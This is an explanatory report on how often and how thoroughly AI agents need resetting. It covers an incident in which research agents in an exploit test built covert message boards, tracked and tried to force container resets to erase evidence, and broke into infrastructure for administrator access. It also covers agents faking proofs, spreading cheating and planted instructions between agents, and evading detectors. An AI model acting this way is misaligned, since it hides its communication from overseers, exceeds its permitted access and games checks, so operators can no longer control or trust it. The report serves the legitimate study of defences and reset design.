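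The board let agents continue work after the agent that started it had ended its run. About ten hours after the founder of the main board wrote its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent then handed out assignments that reached hundreds of agents. Some agents arranged for reports to reach the board after their own runs had ended. Each run still began with a clean context and container, as OpenAI intended, but after 8 July a new agent could catch up on days of other agents' work within minutes of finding the board.

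### Agents tracked the resets of their containers

Some containers crashed and came back in an earlier state, which also returned the agent's record of its recent work to that point. Messages on the board stayed as they were. METR describes one agent that noted in its reasoning that it had found its own messages but did not remember sending them.

Early on 9 July an agent described such a reset on the board and asked whether others had seen one. Others compared cases and argued about causes, and one introduced the label RESETWATCH for the reports. Agents then built automatic logs that posted a regular signal, so that a gap would show when a reset had happened. METR counted 1,547 of these messages by 13 July. Agents also seem to have copied their notes to the board from time to time so that the notes would survive a reset.

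The agents mostly hoped to make use of resets, though they also wanted to preserve their notes. Some thought a reset might restore a target program that they had broken, or swap in an easier one. Others wanted to wipe the part of their record that showed they had already seen the flag. One agent tried to force a reset, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. METR had seen no deliberate attempt succeed by 13 July, and agents wrongly predicted when the next wave of resets would come. After finding the board, agents lost only an estimated 3–4% of their activity to resets.

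OpenAI didn't intend any of these resets as a safety measure, so the episode can't show how agents would respond to one that was. It is relevant, though, to the premise that something outside the agent's influence has to carry out the reset. Agents that had a few days and a place to compare notes investigated the timing and effects of resets, and some risked their own runs to learn more.

### Why the board returned

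Agents that arrived after 6 July might have found something left over from earlier runs, such as a message or a file that the rebuild had missed. Alternatively, nothing may have been left, and the same model may have come up with the same idea again because it faced the same impossible tasks in much the same environment. A more thorough wipe would remove any leftovers, but it wouldn't stop a model from reinventing the board every time.

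The evidence suggests that leftovers don't explain what happened on 8 July. The new service started with empty storage, though METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for this and saw only one transcript from before the switch. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the other new board, which was only hours old. Its transcript shows that it got the idea when it was stuck, noticed that many agents were using the same service, and reasoned that some of them might have the same task. Two agents also separately came up with personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart.

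Unsolved tasks drove much of the discussion on the board. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in, because when they got stuck they kept trying things and eventually tried the package service.

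About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Part of its training took place while the old message board existed. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels to share information and that training had reinforced this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs. OpenAI believes this probably made the agents think more readily of using the package service as a message board.

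So something from before 6 July probably did survive the rebuild, as a tendency in the weights. Nobody could have found it by searching the new service's storage. METR can't confirm this, because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. But several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been making improvised boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. If those reports are right, the tendency isn't limited to one set of weights.

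The available evidence suggests that the message board of 8 July came from a tendency the model acquired in training, combined with impossible tasks and a shared service. No experiment has separated these causes, for example by running the same model only on solvable tasks. The closest is a test OpenAI built after the incident, which measures how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product. The test covers break-ins, not message boards, but it suggests that starting from a different clean state can prevent much of what a model would otherwise do on these tasks.

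On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents based on a different research model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. METR also mentions a later wave of agents that rediscovered the main board after 13 July and adopted its conventions, including signing messages to prove who had written them. Agents didn't need old material to start a board, but those that found some could skip several days of work.

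### Which resets would have been enough?

Some Google DeepMind agents "proved" theorems by redefining the symbols in them. Clearing the memory of the agent that first found this trick would have left it in the shared library, and clearing only the library would have let that agent put it back with another false proof. The platform would have had to clear both at once and then stop accepting such proofs, since the agent had first found the trick without help from its memory or the library.

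The table lists the reset each case needed. Apart from OpenAI's rebuild, nobody tried these resets, so the other entries are inferred from where the researchers found the harmful material.

| Case | Where the trouble survived | Reset needed | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading ideas (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | The soul file, or now and then another file | Restore the original soul file and delete the other files the agent wrote | A meeting with another infected agent |
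| Planted web text (Yang and colleagues) | Recent history or a database of memories | Delete the memory | Another visit to the attacker's page |
| False experience (Srivastava and He) | A store of past successes that users share | Delete the store for every user | The document that filled it |
| False proofs at Google DeepMind | One agent's memory and the shared library | Clear both together | The gap in the proof checker |
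| The board of 8 July | Probably the weights | A checkpoint from before the tendency formed, if one exists | Impossible tasks and a shared service |
| The break-in of 19 July | Keys and code in the package service | Wipe the service and replace the keys | Copies that agents had stored outside OpenAI |

A new session would not have been enough in any of these cases. The resets for the first three are easy and routine if the team knows which files count as memory. Restoring the soul file is quick only if the harness keeps a master copy that the agent can't edit. In the false-experience attack, the store is a folder on disk, so a team that deletes only the agent's official notes could miss it.

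OpenAI's rebuild of 6 July was a reasonable reset for a compromised service, which is the problem responders thought they had. OpenAI concedes that those leading the incident response didn't understand at the time how important the message board was. Test runs resumed the next day with the same kind of tasks, and the containers still shared a package service.

The response that began on 19 July went much further. Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs and soon blocked the test altogether. They disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster. Later they removed the package service from the research containers. OpenAI also shut down the family of research models and locked away their weights, which withdrew the models rather than resetting them. Going back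 to an earlier checkpoint might not have helped much, because OpenAI would first have had to work out when the tendency set in. On 29 July, six days after reporting the whole family shut down, OpenAI found one more checkpoint still in light use.

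## How often would agents have to be reset?

Resetting an agent every few minutes gives an attacker little time to use it, but also leaves the agent little time to do its job. For one agent working alone, a simple model balances the harm from attacks against the lost work and gives a best interval measured in hours. Agents that can infect one another need a different model, which gives a much shorter interval.

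### One agent working alone

Suppose that compromises strike an agent at random, λ times an hour on average, and that nobody notices them, so each one lasts until the next reset. The operators reset the agent every T hours, and every reset fully restores the clean state. After t hours, the chance that the agent is already compromised is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. Averaging this over the interval gives the share of its time that the agent spends compromised:

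1 − (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)/(λT)

When λT is small, this is about λT/2. A compromise occurs in a given interval with probability about λT, and on average it starts halfway through, so it lasts for half the interval.

Let each reset cost c, counting the interruption and any work the agent has to repeat, and let each compromised hour do harm h. The average cost per hour is then about c/T + hλT/2. Resetting less often shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the total is lowest where the two are equal:

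T = √(2c/(hλ))

For example, if an agent is compromised once every 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01), each compromised hour does $50 of harm, and each reset costs $4, the best interval between resets is √(8/0.5), or 4 hours. Resets then cost $1 an hour, expected harm adds another $1 an hour, and the agent spends about 2% of its time compromised.

Nobody knows λ exactly, but because of the square root, small errors in estimating it add little to the cost. A team that thinks compromises are four times rarer than they are will reset every 8 hours and pay $2.50 an hour instead of $2. But a team whose estimate is 100 times too high will reset every 24 minutes and pay about $10 an hour, nearly all of it for the resets.

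### An agent that improves as it works

This calculation treats the agent's accumulated notes as worthless. Suppose instead that the agent's hourly output rises by g for each hour since the last reset. Over an interval of T hours the average gain is gT/2, which has the same form as the expected harm, hλT/2, but the opposite sign. The cost per hour becomes c/T + (hλ − g)T/2, and the best interval becomes

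T = √(2c/(hλ − g))

In the example, hλ is 0.5, so each further hour without a reset adds 50 cents an hour to the expected harm. If each further hour also adds 30 cents an hour to the value of the agent's output, the best interval grows from 4 hours to about 6.3. If that gain, g, is 50 cents or more, the formula has no solution. Experience then adds at least as much value as risk, so resetting isn't worthwhile until learning levels off.

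Suppose g is 60 cents and the agent stops improving after ten hours. Each reset now costs $34 instead of the original $4, because the agent needs ten hours to catch up and produces $30 less in that time than it would have at full skill. With this higher cost, the first formula gives an interval of about 11.7 hours, a little after the agent has learned all it can.

Output can also fall with time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, a 2026 study that introduces a test of ageing in agents, found that long-lived agents can become less reliable from session to session, even with frozen weights, because the contents of their memory drift. The decline can be hard to notice because the agents' replies may still be well formed. If the value of an agent's hourly output fell by 30 cents with each hour of running, the best reset interval would shorten to about 3.2 hours, even with the same risk of compromise.

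### Where the simple model fails

The model assumes that harm builds up steadily, but some harm happens at once, as when the telemetry package copied the payment service's access key to a stranger's server. The reset interval doesn't affect that kind of loss, so h should include only the harm that a compromised agent continues to do.

The risk of compromise also varies over time. The payment agent ran little risk while converting code and much more when it searched the web, so a reset after each stretch of reading untrusted pages may protect it better than one every four hours. An attacker who knows the timetable can attack just after a reset. Each compromise then lasts the whole interval instead of half of it on average, and the best interval in the example drops from 4 hours to 2.8.

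The formulas are useful only for intervals that are short compared with the usual gap between compromises. In this model, harm never exceeds $50 an hour, the rate when the agent is compromised all the time, while the gains from learning, at 30 cents an hour, keep growing. The exact formula therefore makes it cheaper to leave the agent alone for 160 hours than to reset it every 6.3 hours, but only because it assumes that the agent improves forever and that a compromise never gets worse.

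Finally, the model assumes that a reset removes the whole problem, which a new session often doesn't.

### Older computers had the same problem

The square root comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). Computer jobs that ran for hours would sometimes crash, so operators saved their progress at checkpoints and restarted from the latest one. Frequent saves wasted machine time, but longer gaps between saves meant repeating more work after a crash. Young's best interval is √(2SF), where S is the time a save takes and F is the average time between failures. For an IBM machine that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, that was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the formula for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

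Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens, but the operators of a compromised agent can't count on that. Young also treated failures as random while admitting that real ones cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." Compromises of an agent would cluster the same way if a reset left their cause in place.

Saving progress helps a program recover after a crash, whereas software rejuvenation restarts it before one happens. *Software rejuvenation*, by Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), defines the technique as stopping a program gracefully and restarting it at once from a clean internal state, and recommends doing this to servers periodically, when they are least busy. In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, Dohi later derived the restart schedule with the lowest long-run cost. In *Minimizing Completion Time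 of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues combined restarts with saved progress. Agents can do the same by writing a handoff note before a reset, but the note may carry the fault the reset was meant to clear into the next session.

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a service designed to withstand deliberate attacks. It runs on several servers, called replicas, which all process the same requests, and it works correctly as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty, even if the faulty ones send false messages. An attacker with enough time could take over the replicas one by one. Castro and Liskov therefore recover each replica periodically, even if nothing looks wrong, because a compromised replica may behave normally until others are compromised too. The attacker then has to take over at least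 a third of the replicas within a short window. In tests with a simulated 30-second reboot, that window could be as short as 4 minutes for a small file system and 10.5 minutes for a larger one.

Recovery works only if the attacker can't interfere with it. A hardware timer interrupts each replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory, which reboots the machine with a write-protected copy of its software. A separate chip holds the replica's private key and never outputs it. The recovery also replaces the keys that protect messages between replicas, so an attacker can't keep impersonating a machine after losing control of it. For an agent, the equivalent is to keep the timer, the reset program and the clean copy where the agent can't write to them, and to issue new credentials at each reset.

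A recovering replica can repair its data by checking it against the other replicas, which hold identical copies. Agents have different notes, so no majority can show which notes are right. Castro and Liskov also warn that replication helps little if the machines tend to fail together, which agents with the same weights are likely to do.

### When a reset agent can catch the problem again

After a reset, an agent that works with others may pick up the removed material again from agents that still carry it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) projected in *AgentWorm* how a self-copying message would spread among 40,000 agents on the OpenClaw harness. They used what epidemiologists call an SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), in which an agent can be reinfected as soon as its operators clean it. The model would also fit other harmful material that agents pass on.

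In each cycle, an infected agent contacts k others, and each contact infects a healthy agent with probability a. While nearly all agents are healthy, one infected agent becomes 1 + ka infected agents by the end of the cycle. Operators meanwhile clean a share γ of the infected agents. As the infection grows, more contacts reach agents that already have it, until new infections only replace the ones that the operators remove. At that point the infected share is

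1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + ka)

The infection dies out if cleaning more than cancels the growth, which happens when (1 + ka)(1 − γ) < 1, or equivalently when γ > ka/(1 + ka).

Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per cycle and took *a* from their own tests. It averaged 0.63 across the five models, ranging from 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant, to 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant. The table applies the formulas to these values and to agents with fewer contacts.

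| Contacts per cycle | Attack success rate | Infected if operators clean 5% a cycle | Infected if operators clean 50% a cycle | Cleaning needed for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 97% | 58% | more than 81% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 95% | 37% | more than 67% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 94% | 15% | more than 56% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 90% | 0% | more than 39% |

The 5% stands for occasional manual checks, and at that rate a resistant model does almost no better than a compliant one. The number of contacts matters as much as the success rate, because only their product enters the formula. The formula can't give a reset interval in hours, because a cycle lasts as long as an agent takes to make its k contacts. An agent that messages five others every ten minutes needs cleaning far more often than one that does so once a day.

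Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent widespread infection. That holds for the rates they tried, which went up to 50%, but by their own formula the infection dies out at higher rates. Their most successful defence amounts to a very frequent reset. It runs the agent's tools in a sandbox that discards any change to the agent's configuration file when the session ends, and no infection took hold in any trial that used it. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files they could read had this sandbox switched on. Restarting an agent did not remove the message, which was still in the configuration file after five restarts in all 90 trials.

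The projection probably overstates how fast infections would spread. It assumes five contacts and that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to spread more slowly because other traffic would bury the message and people might notice it.

### What researchers have measured

An epidemic model needs three rates: how often agents go wrong on their own, how often they copy others, and how often they correct themselves. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested for the first two using 20 simulated office and technical tasks. In each task, an agent could take a forbidden action or a safe one, and a log it couldn't alter recorded what it did.

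Four models took the forbidden action in 0–5% of cases when they received an ordinary request, and in 10–90% when they received the harmful request directly. In the last condition, the researchers used a modified model with weakened refusals to write the start of a session in which an agent accepted the harmful request, looked into the task and prepared the forbidden action without carrying it out. They gave this history to each tested agent as its own, with the message "Continue", and the agents took the action in 40–95% of cases.

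Wu and colleagues did not measure self-correction, so an agent that did no harm may have recovered, run out of time or stalled. In 60 runs with shortened histories, DeepSeek's model never took the forbidden action, but it timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. The rate of spontaneous failure is also uncertain, because a model that fails in 0 of 20 tasks could have a true rate of up to about 14%. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would almost never show up in 20 tests, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure each day.

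In their model, an outbreak can sustain itself if each rogue session spreads the behaviour to more than one other agent on average. If the measured 40–95% were the chance that an agent adopts the behaviour when a rogue session hands it work, operators would have to reset rogue sessions before they had handed work to an average of 2.5 agents each at 40%, or just over one at 95%. This is a rough guide, since the experiment covered a single handoff of an artificial history and never tested whether the recipient would pass the behaviour on.

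Cheating spread much more slowly in Vaid's networks of 256 agents. On the problem where it caught on, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, growing by a factor of about 1.4 each round. If contagion explained all of that growth, resetting roughly 30% of the agents each round would be enough to stop it. But some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and in a separate experiment 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, so resetting the cheaters would not have removed every cause. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%.

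A problem can spread between agents that never talk to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants with private memories, whose users exchange ordinary documents. A planted instruction gets into one assistant's memory, then into a report that assistant writes, then into the memory of the assistant that reads the report. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight. The main version of the attack relied on assistants sending their drafts to a web service run by the attacker, so blocking unknown services would stop that route. A user who resets only their own assistant could get the instruction back from the next shared report.

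### Resetting agents one at a time or all together

Suppose operators can reset each agent only once every four cycles. If they stagger the resets, they reset a quarter of the agents each cycle, and the other three-quarters can reinfect them. The formula for a lone agent still gives the infected share, but λ now rises with the share of colleagues that are infected. With five contacts a cycle, the infected share settles at about 68% for an attack success rate of 0.40 and 81% for 0.84. To end the infection with staggered resets, operators would have to reset every agent at least once every 1.8 cycles at the lower success rate and once every 1.2 cycles at the higher one.

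If the operators instead reset every agent and shared store at the same moment, no infected agent or store is left to reinfect the others. Suppose a new infection enters one agent right after the reset. Four cycles later it has reached about 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 agents at the lower success rate, or 5.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 731 at the higher one, which is less than 2% of 40,000, and the next reset removes it. The operators perform the same number of resets in both cases. They can't wait much longer, though, because after eight cycles the faster infection would have reached more than 90% of the agents.

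A simultaneous reset has to reach almost every infected agent. If it misses more than one in 731 (or one in 81 for the slower infection), more agents will be infected by the next reset than before this one. An infected file in a shared store could reinfect agents even faster, because many may read it at once. OpenClaw's agents belong to thousands of separate owners, so nobody can reset them all together.

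A company can reset all its own agents at once, but then they all stop working and lose their notes at the same time. Castro and Liskov staggered their recoveries for this reason and never recovered more replicas at once than the service could do without. One compromise is to reset agents in groups that rarely deal with outsiders, so that each agent comes back to colleagues that have also been reset. The only evidence on this comes from Vaid's networks, where cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbours mostly knew each other and 34% when links were random, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

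Even a perfect reset lasts only until something starts the problem again, which took less than three days after OpenAI rebuilt its package service.

### Resetting on a schedule or on detection

A team could also reset an agent whenever a monitor reports trouble. If monitoring catches a share d of compromises soon after they begin, only the rest last until the next scheduled reset, and the best interval becomes √(2c/(hλ(1 − d))). In the first example, a monitor that catches three-quarters of compromises would lengthen the interval from 4 hours to 8, and one that catches about 94% would lengthen it to 16. False alarms offset some of this gain, since a monitor that triggers a needless reset every 4 hours causes as many resets as the original schedule.

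When agents can infect each other, an infected agent has to be detected before its next contact with another agent. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, studied agents that chat in random pairs and store images from their conversations. An attacker plants one image that makes an agent misbehave and that the agent keeps retrieving and passing on. Before each conversation, their defence has every agent simulate several future conversations in different roles. An infected agent keeps retrieving the same image, so its simulated replies are unusually similar. The defence then rolls back the agent's recent images, or searches the older ones if the infection isn't new. With the defence, the highest share of agents ever infected fell from over 95% to under 5.47%.

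In their setting, an infected agent can pass the image on only when it asks the questions, about half the time. An infection therefore persists only if its chance of spreading in such a chat is more than twice an infected agent's chance of recovering in a round. An image that spreads in 84% of these chats would die out if more than 42% of infected agents recovered each round, whereas agents with five contacts a cycle would need 81% to recover.

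The detector depends on the planted image making agents repeat themselves. A capable attacker would try to avoid that, and an ordinary bad habit wouldn't cause it. A team with a good monitor should therefore also reset agents on a schedule, and it needs to notice when somebody extends the time between resets. In Castro and Liskov's system, the replicas time each recovery and can alert an administrator if one takes too long.

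## What does an agent lose, and sometimes gain, by starting fresh?

The best interval between resets depends on how much an agent's work improves with experience, and the formulas for a single agent assume a value for that improvement. Most tests can't measure it, because they give an agent a single task and then wipe its state. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents twice in *Continual Learning Bench*, once with their accumulated state and once with a reset before every problem. Experience helped a lot on some jobs, made almost no difference on others, and sometimes did harm.

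### Six jobs with something to learn

The benchmark, released in June 2026, has six tasks, each a series of related problems that share a hidden pattern. The agent can't know the pattern from its training and nobody explains it, so it has to work it out from earlier problems. Two or three specialists per task checked that the work was realistic and that practice ought to help.

| Task | Problems | What the agent does | What only experience reveals |
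|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Answers questions about product reviews by querying an unfamiliar database | What the tables and columns mean |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Repairs two open-source Python projects, one after the other | Where the important code is and how to run the tests |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Reports which parts of a radio band are in use | Transmitters that happen to be silent during the current scan |
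| Patient survival | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 patient groups from five studies of an invented disease | How variables with different names and codes match up across studies |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Forecasts five years of furniture sales from one store's past year | Growth rates that hold across years and stores |
| Poker | 120 | Plays hands against opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses |

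The gain on a problem is the agent's score with its accumulated state minus the same agent's score on that problem after a reset. A hard problem lowers both scores, so the difference reflects what the agent carried over. Because the tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues convert each gain into a share of the improvement that was still possible:

normalized gain = (S − R) / (M − R)

Here S is the average score with accumulated state, R is the average score with resets, and M is the highest possible score. If an agent averages 0.4 with resets and 0.7 without them on a task whose maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. A negative gain means the agent did better with resets.

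### Forty questions about one database

The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments, and the researchers made it as awkward as an old company database. They abbreviated the column names, so *prc* means price and *vrf* means a verified purchase. Electronics prices are in cents and the others are in dollars. Some product groups have tables that others lack, and a decoy column holds outdated average ratings for only some of the office products.

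The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of those 15 queries it used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that remembers the earlier questions already knows which table holds electronics reviews and that a 1 in the *vrf* column marks a verified purchase, so it needs one query and scores 0.93. A freshly reset agent has to find these facts first, so it needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

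That difference is small, and most of the loss from a reset comes from questions the fresh agent gets completely wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.38 per question when it kept the whole conversation and 0.16 when the researchers reset it each time.

A database migration after question 20 makes some of the agent's knowledge false. The electronics data gains a column of updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query on it still runs and returns an outdated price. Separate year and month columns replace the single timestamp for musical instrument reviews, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. The table of instrument attributes loses rows and is renamed with the ending *_legacy*, and a new table replaces it. Office products gain a second column for verified purchases, which covers only 70% of the rows.

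An agent that trusts its memory will keep using the old columns. A reset agent has nothing to unlearn, but it still has to notice that there are two price columns and choose the right one. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Yet over all 40 questions, each of the twelve systems did better with its accumulated state than with resets. The best of them, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.55 with its state and 0.21 without it.

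### How much experience helped

The simplest method, which keeps the whole conversation in the context, had the highest normalized gain across the six tasks, 25.4%, when run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives this system's average score per problem on each task, calculated from the benchmark's totals.

| Task | Score with resets | Score with state | Highest possible | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
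| Sales forecasting | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Patient survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for much of the average, which would be about 16% without it. The retailer in that task discards all but the past year's records, so an agent that is reset loses data it can't look up again. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about as much with resets as without them, and the small difference could be due to chance.

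Purpose-built memory systems did worse than the leading system. A notepad that Sonnet 4.6 rewrote as it worked gave a gain of 18.2%. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each problem, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost $62.80 per run, about twice as much as the leader. But a fair comparison has to use the same model. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole conversation gave a gain of 20.1%, while Mem0, which extracts facts and fetches the ten most relevant ones at each step, gave 20.2%. The figures differ slightly on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9%. The sequences are also fairly short. An agent that runs for months can't keep its whole conversation in the context, so it will need some kind of memory system.

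Only older models have results on this benchmark. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems, whose models came out between December 2025 and April 2026. Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which agents play a wilderness adventure board game obscure enough that models know little about it from training. An agent plays ten games, taking notes, and is scored on the better of the last two. Epoch AI compares that score with the score of an agent that plays only two games, without practice. When the test launched in July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading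 models achieved two or three more.

So an agent's notes seem to be getting more valuable as models improve, which makes deleting them a bigger loss. Epoch AI has so far found little benefit in giving agents more practice by extending the run to 18 games. An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

### What a fresh agent no longer has

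**Facts about one workplace** are usually the easiest thing to replace. After a reset, the payment agent would have to rediscover that its tests need a local database, which might take one failed test run. It would have to do this after every reset, but the extra work stays small as long as the information is still there to find.

Skills are harder to pass on. Xu and colleagues compare an agent's notes to a diary. A person has to look up a lesson written in a diary to benefit from it, but can use a lesson they have absorbed anywhere. An agent with frozen weights has only its notes, so deleting its memory returns its skill exactly to the level it had on release.

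Keeping the notes doesn't guarantee that the agent will use them well. In the patient survival task, one agent reached the fifteenth problem with notes on earlier studies, which covered variables that the new study lacked. It decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the new study and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored 0.005, barely better than reporting the study's overall average for every group. Researchers still disagree about whether text can carry the hardest skills or whether the model has to learn them in its weights.

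**Progress on a long task** is lost if it is recorded only in the context. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 web search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued, limited to the number of actions the original run had taken from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve compressing models, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5.

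For the coding tasks, Chen and colleagues also let the agent continue without any history or summary. The results show what it loses in a new session, and what it loses if the files are also reset.

| Where the run stopped | Files and history both gone | Files kept, history gone | Files kept, history summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
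| Three-quarters of the way | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Late in a job, the files hold most of the progress. Deleting them sets the agent back partly because its actions are limited. If it starts again after using three-quarters of them, it has only a quarter left to redo the work. A summary adds information that isn't in the files, such as rejected approaches and the plan for the remaining steps.

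An agent doing web search keeps its evidence in its context, so it loses more the later it is interrupted. Agents finished 52.9% of tasks when interrupted early and 34.6% when interrupted late. Some summaries left things out, and the agent repeated work until it ran out of actions. Others presented tentative findings as settled, and the agent was then more likely to stop too soon.

**A user's preferences** often exist only in the conversation or the agent's memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes Spiral, a writing tool that stores its publisher's editorial principles and each user's voice in memory and returns only drafts that match them. If the team deleted that memory, Spiral could not recover a user's voice by searching files, and the user would have to make the same corrections again.

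Some preferences are prohibitions, such as never contacting a certain client directly. If the user gave such a rule only in conversation, a reset deletes it and compaction may drop it too. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that agents reliably obeyed standing rules while they could see them, but that summaries tended to drop the rules because summarizing focuses on continuing the task. Anything that must survive belongs in the standing instructions, which the harness reloads each time.

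**The ability to account for past actions** matters most after something has gone wrong. If the engineer resets the payment agent on Friday and then asks why it installed the telemetry package, the new instance won't remember the decision and may offer a plausible guess.

Teams can avoid this loss by keeping records outside the part they reset. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes hosted agents that write every event to a log outside the context and the container. A new session can read selected parts of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory creates a permanent version, so the engineer could see when the note about the package first appeared. The new instance would be reconstructing events from documents, as an outside investigator would. Reading the forum page in the log would also put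 the injected instruction back into its context.

### An employee who is always on the first day

Employers put up with a new worker's mistakes because they expect fewer of them later. Suppose a manager spends 30 minutes guiding a worker through a task, and the worker does 250 such tasks a year. If the worker never learns, the guidance takes 125 hours a year. If each task cuts the guidance needed for the next one by 10%, the total is about 5 hours. An agent that resets completely after each task is like the worker who never learns, and for many jobs the manager would be better off doing the work alone.

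The argument also applies across a whole company. A thousand instances of an agent meet more customers and odd cases in a week than one employee does in years, but with complete resets, none of that experience improves the next week's work.

Companies can partly answer this argument by writing the guidance down once and giving it to every instance, whereas nobody can copy a trained employee. Such a file would have solved most of the puzzles in the first half of the database task. Agents also start out with far more general knowledge than a new employee. The argument is therefore strongest when the manager can't easily say what a good worker knows, or when the facts change faster than anybody updates the file.

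### When the history does harm

Continual Learning Bench tested twelve systems on six tasks, and accumulated state lowered the total score in 16 of the 72 combinations, though some of these drops are small enough to be chance. All 16 were in poker, patient survival and bug fixing. The largest drop was in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when the researchers reset it before each hand. Changes in opponents during the task may explain part of this drop, since a rule that works against one player may not work against the next.

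Agents also gave too much weight to their latest experience. In the sales task, one agent decided after a round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for king-size beds in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its next score was slightly lower, so it switched to forecasting growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. The years of sales it had already seen should have counted for more than either round of feedback.

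Long conversations hurt performance even when the facts don't change. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models became slightly less able and much less reliable, and once they went wrong, they didn't recover.

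Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces. The drop ranged from 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.22 for the small open model Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then tried a partial reset. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because later answers build on earlier code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies. Filler text as long as the original replies worked as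 well as the single word, so the problem was the content of the replies and not simply their length.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, removing a single reply improved the result. Most replies made no difference when removed, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation did not predict whether removing it would help, so deleting the oldest material is a poor way to remove the harmful part. Identifying a harmful reply with this method requires rerunning the conversation and grading the answer, which an agent usually can't do while working.

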